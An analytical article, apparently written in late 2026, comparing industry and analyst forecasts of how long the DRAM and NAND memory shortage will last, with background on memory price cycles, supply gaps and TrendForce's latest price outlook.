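| Year | Supply | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 too few |
| 2 | 125 | 150 | 25 too few |
| 3 | 160 | 170 | 10 too few |
| 4 | 200 | 185 | 15 too many |

Supply grows in year 2, but orders grow more, so the gap between them widens. Sellers don't have to cut prices until year 4. An analyst who forecast more supply in year 2 and another who forecast a shortage until year 4 would both be right.

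Headlines tend to merge the forecasts for DRAM and NAND. *Memory and SSD shortages extending to 2028*, from the storage blog Borecraft, gives one date for both in its title. The article itself, based on remarks by the SSD controller designer Silicon Motion, forecasts that the DRAM shortage will ease from late 2027 and that NAND will stay tight for longer.

### The forecasts current in May

| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Event |
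|---|---|---|---|
| Sumit Sadana, Micron | About 18 May | Shortage lasts well beyond 2028 | Supply meets demand |
| Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron | 22 May | Shortage lasts well beyond 2026 | Supply meets demand |
| Sanjay Mehrotra, Micron | 22 May | Meaningful new supply from 2028 | Supply improves |
| Chey Tae-won, SK Group | 16 March | Shortage lasts until about 2030 | Supply meets demand |
| Chung-Won Shu, Transcend | 11 May | Short in 2026 and 2027, perhaps into 2028 | Supply meets demand |
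| Analysts in the Financial Times | By 6 May | No easing before 2028 | Supply improves |
| Kyung Kye-hyun, formerly of Samsung | By 21 May | Market may turn in late 2027 or early 2028 | Supply surges |
| Willy Shih, Harvard | 11 May | The boom ends in a crash, no date given | Prices fall |

Micron's two executives gave different dates within a week. Beren quotes Mehrotra as saying the shortage would last "well beyond 2026", which is consistent with Sadana's later date but commits the company to much less. Sadana was negotiating five-year supply agreements at the time, and buyers have more reason to sign one if they expect the shortage to last past 2028.

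Chey made his forecast in March and still held it in early June, when he also planned to double SK hynix's wafer capacity within five years, according to a headline reposted by NewMaxx (2026), *SK hynix to double memory wafer capacity within five years, chairman says*. Accounts of what he said in March differ slightly. Reuters' *SK Group chairman says wafer shortage to last until 2030* (2026) reports that the shortage will last until 2030, while The Korea Times (2026) reports that it could last through that year. Free Malaysia Today's *SK Hynix says memory chip crunch to persist until 2030* (2026) reports that makers are unlikely to meet demand fully until around 2030, so the shortage could ease gradually over several years before then.

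Chey reasoned that adding wafer capacity takes at least four to five years. Counting from March 2026, that gives 2030 or 2031, so he seems to have based his date on the time needed to build a factory from scratch. Several factories were already under construction, however. Chey also stood to gain from a long boom, since SK Group controls SK hynix, which was considering a share listing in the United States.

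Transcend's chairman had chips to sell, as the company had made a final purchase of an older type of industrial flash from Samsung and Sandisk, enough to last until the end of 2026, according to Borecraft's *Transcend chair says memory shortage runs into 2028* (2026). Han's *Transcend chair sees AI memory supercycle* reported that the chairman compared AI to the invention of steam power and electricity.

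People with less to gain mostly forecast an earlier end to the shortage or a worse outlook for the chipmakers. The Financial Times analysts, cited by TrendForce, based their date on how long factories take to build. Çıtak (2026) reported that Kyung, a former head of Samsung's chip division, expected supply to surge, partly because of Chinese expansion. According to Outlook Respawn, Kyung cited research estimating that world memory capacity would reach 6 million wafers a month by the second half of 2027, and warned that demand could weaken after 2028 if big technology companies earned too little from AI.

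Shih, who has followed the industry since the 1980s, told Roytburg that this was the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". He bases this view on how earlier booms ended.

### The ordinary memory cycle

A typical cycle has four stages:

1. **Shortage.** A new use for memory, such as Windows PCs or smartphones, raises demand faster than makers can add supply. Prices and profits jump.
2. **Investment.** Makers spend the profits on new factories and denser chips, while worried customers order more than they need.
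3. **Glut.** The new capacity arrives at about the same time, often just as customers start using up their stocks instead of buying.
4. **Price collapse.** Makers keep their expensive factories running, so prices fall a long way. They then cut investment, which leaves them short of factories when demand recovers.

Chipmakers can build too much capacity even if each one judges the shortage correctly. Suppose customers want 110 units and the industry can make 100. Three makers see the gap of 10, and each builds a factory to fill it. When all three factories open, the industry can make 130 units, and prices fall unless demand has grown by 20 by then.

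Patel and colleagues found that earlier memory supercycles tended to peak and turn down within one or two years. Factory output sometimes fell from about 95% of capacity to as little as 50%. Prices can also fall quickly. The contract price of one common DDR3 product dropped about 46% in 2010, from roughly $46.50 in the first half of the year to $25 in November.

Cloud companies drove the boom of 2017–18 by buying servers with more memory in each. Prices rose for nine quarters in a row, according to the investment blog dariusdark (2026), in *Stop Buying Memory Stocks*. Then memory makers added capacity while cloud companies slowed their purchases. By the end of 2019, prices had fallen 33% and profits 50%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the blog gives no source for them and was arguing against buying memory shares. According to the blog, analysts in 2018 had also declared the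 boom-and-bust cycle dead.

The next boom began with the pandemic, when people working and studying at home needed PCs and cloud services. Customers placed double and triple orders, and prices peaked in 2021. Demand then dropped, leaving the industry with 31 weeks' supply of chips in the first quarter of 2023, according to Hutcheson (2025) in *The Chip Insider®*. In October 2025, DRAM makers had two to four weeks' supply.

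Deloitte puts the usual length of a price surge at 12 to 18 months. The 2017–18 boom probably lasted longer, at nine quarters (27 months). By December 2026, conventional DRAM prices had been rising for about 18 months, so the current boom is not yet unusually long, although its price increases are unusual.

### Why this boom might last longer

Economists use "supercycle" for an expansion that often lasts decades, such as electrification. In the memory industry, the word usually means a boom that is bigger and longer than normal. Those who predict a supercycle in memory argue that AI demand will last, factories are slow to build, denser chips add less to supply than they used to, and contracts now bind customers.

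#### Lasting demand

Servers accounted for 60 to 70% of memory demand by the spring of 2026, up from about 30% before the AI boom, according to the investment bank Jefferies. If AI use keeps growing, demand no longer depends on how often people replace phones and PCs. TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* calls the result chronic undersupply rather than a cycle. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* adds that most forecasts leave out humanoid robots and other machines that could need a lot of memory later in the decade.

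But this also makes memory demand depend on a small group of buyers and their ability to raise money. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. The biggest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which means trouble in one place could easily spread. If lenders became nervous, data center projects could stop regardless of how many people use AI.

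High memory prices add to the strain. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that memory would take 47% of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total spending rose by half. SemiAnalysis estimated 30% rather than 47%, so TrendForce's figures may be too high.

The forecast for 2027 also implies that total spending on processors, buildings and everything else besides memory would fall by 9%. For every $100 the companies spend in 2026, $47 goes to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going to memory and $48 to everything else. Memory is of little use without processors, so cloud companies would probably resist the price increases before memory prices rose that far.

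Orders may also overstate demand, as they did during the pandemic, because some customers order twice or buy for stock.

#### Slow factories

New factories could add little to output in 2026. MS Hwang of Counterpoint said 2028 was the earliest that all the makers' expansion plans could add to output at the same time, according to Benzinga's *The Memory Bottleneck Is Set To Persist Until 2028, Expert Says* (2026). The delay was bad for customers in 2026, and it did not rule out a later glut, which could hurt memory makers in 2028.

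Long construction times can make the glut worse, because makers have to commit money years before they know what demand will be. Shih recalled a memory executive who was waiting for the right point in the cycle to start a new factory. About three years later, Shih thought the right time would have been when they first spoke.

Chinese makers are also expanding, and for now they will affect NAND more than DRAM. TrendForce expected them to reach almost 19% of the world's NAND bits, according to TechSpot's *NAND shortages could finally ease in 2027*.

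#### Weak density gains

The slowdown in density gains is the best reason to expect this shortage to last longer than earlier ones, because it results from physical limits and would continue even if confidence in AI fell.

The argument doesn't rule out a glut, though. Patel and colleagues point out that makers continue converting older lines when demand weakens, so supply can keep growing well into a slump. The argument is also weaker for NAND, where makers can still add layers.

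#### Binding contracts

By early 2026, the largest AI hardware companies said they had secured chips as far ahead as 2028, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by climateerinvest (2026). Minimum volumes and deposits make it costly for customers to leave, and a maker with guaranteed sales is less likely to slash prices in a panic.

Hutcheson wrote in November 2025 that he would be surprised if long-term supply agreements returned, and that he did not expect them to last if they did, because customers always want lower prices. The agreements did return, but whether they last will become clear only in a slump.

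Late in 2026, some Chinese cloud companies reduced their planned purchases of server DRAM for 2027, which was the first small test of their long-term agreements. They cut only orders outside those agreements, according to UDN's *集邦下修2027年記憶體產值預估 NAND價格轉跌、DRAM漲幅收斂*. Prices were still rising, though, so the companies had no cheaper chips to switch to.

### The size of the gap

How long the shortage lasts also depends on its initial size, and estimates for 2026 differ widely. Micron's figures show a third to a half of its key customers' demand going unmet. Chey said wafer supply was more than 20% below demand. But in July, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) put the gap between DRAM supply and demand at only 1 to 2%. It put the NAND gap at 4 to 5%, TechSpot reported.

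TrendForce probably counts demand after high prices have discouraged some buyers, while Micron counts what its customers ask for. A phone maker that wanted 12 GB in each phone but settled for 8 GB would be short of memory by Micron's measure, but perhaps not by TrendForce's.

The smaller figure, 2%, matters more for prices. With DRAM output growing by just over 20% a year, a 2% gap would become a surplus if demand grew just a few percentage points more slowly than supply. A gap of a third or more would take years to close. If prices fell, some buyers discouraged by high prices would return, which would slow the decline.

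### What happened after May

The makers became more confident in their forecasts over the year. In June, Micron expected supply to stay tight beyond 2027 and improve gradually in 2028 (Jacobs, *Micron CEO expects memory shortages to stretch beyond 2027*). On 30 September, Mehrotra expected conditions in both 2027 and 2028 to be "much tighter" than in 2026 and could not say when supply would catch up (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). The two statements are compatible if demand grows faster than supply, as in year 2 of the example.

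Micron had also committed more than 75% of its 2027 output, and most of its talks with customers were about 2028. These commitments are better evidence than the forecast because customers were committing money, but they show only that customers expected to need the chips.

SK hynix chief executive Kwak Noh-jung said on 27 August that the company expected the shortage to last through the end of 2030, though nobody knew exactly, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026). In October, Samsung expected AI demand to exceed supply by far more in 2027 than in 2026, RTTNews reported.

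Module makers also expected a long shortage. The chief executive of Team Group thought that the worst would last until mid-2027 and that supply and demand were unlikely to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Adata's chairman gave the longest forecast, telling reporters in July that DRAM could stay in short supply for another ten years. Both companies were holding large stocks of chips.

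Independent forecasters became less certain that the shortage would last long. In September, the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected the supply gap to narrow significantly in 2027 and thought the market might shrink in 2029, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*. In late November, TrendForce went further, with a base case in which conventional DRAM prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028, according to UDN's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*. In its pessimistic case for memory makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

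TrendForce gave several reasons. Memory supply would keep growing, while makers of phones and PCs could not afford further price increases. Chinese cloud companies were ordering less, although North American cloud companies had taken most of the chips they gave up. Power was limited, American policy on data centers might become stricter after the midterm elections, and Nvidia might lend less to smaller AI cloud companies. TrendForce said it was not yet clear how much these possible changes would reduce demand.

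Digitec's *Trendforce* points out that falling prices in early 2028 would be hard to reconcile with Micron's forecast of a much tighter market that year. Micron made its forecast before the fourth-quarter order cuts, and it covered all memory, including HBM, while TrendForce's forecast covers conventional DRAM. Micron also benefits from talk of scarcity. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* reports that the chief executive of the PC maker Acer accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. But Acer buys memory, so it would benefit if customers stopped believing the memory makers.

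### The latest prices and revenue

DRAM prices were still rising in December. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that industry revenue rose 24.5% in the third quarter to more than $192.6 billion, and that TrendForce still expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise 10 to 15% in the fourth. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected 2027 increases of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second and 0 to 5% in each of the last two, which compound to 8 to 31% over the year.

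For NAND, by contrast, TrendForce expected in late November that supply would exceed demand and contract prices would fall in 2027. Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders for data center SSDs because they could not get enough GPUs to go with them, and phone and PC makers were putting less storage in each device. In the spring, Silicon Motion had forecast nearly the opposite, with the DRAM shortage easing first.

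By November, an end to the boom was foreseeable, but TrendForce still forecast more revenue for 2027 than it had in May. It expected $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND, or $1.57 trillion together, though it described these forecasts as cuts. In May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) had forecast $1.28 trillion.

Memory would still be expensive when prices first began to fall. If TrendForce's forecasts for the second half of 2026 are right, conventional DRAM will cost roughly 5.5 to 6.5 times as much at the end of the year as it did in the summer of 2025. The brokerage GF Securities expects prices to halve in 2028, from $16 per gigabyte to $8, according to TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?*. Even then, DRAM would cost around three times as much as before the surge.

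### How the May forecasts look in December

| Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mehrotra: well beyond 2026 | Likely to be right for DRAM; doubtful for NAND |
| Shu: DRAM and NAND short through 2027 | Plausible for DRAM; TrendForce expects a NAND surplus |
| Financial Times analysts: no easing before 2028 | Plausible for DRAM; NAND is likely to ease sooner |
| Kyung: a turn in late 2027 or early 2028 | Too early to judge, but close to TrendForce's two cases for DRAM |
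| Sadana: well beyond 2028 | Too early to judge |
| Chey: about 2030 | Too early to judge |
| Shih: a crash, undated | Cannot fail by any particular date |

The evidence so far rules out a quick end to the DRAM shortage in 2026, and none of these speakers had predicted one. It is too early to tell whether the boom will end in 2028 or last until 2030, because the new factories have barely started to add supply and falling prices have not yet tested the long-term contracts.

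TrendForce has less stake in the answer than the memory makers do, so its forecast for 2028 deserves more weight than theirs. But its January 2026 forecast of DRAM prices was far too low even for the quarter that had just begun. A forecast more than a year ahead could easily be wrong by several quarters.
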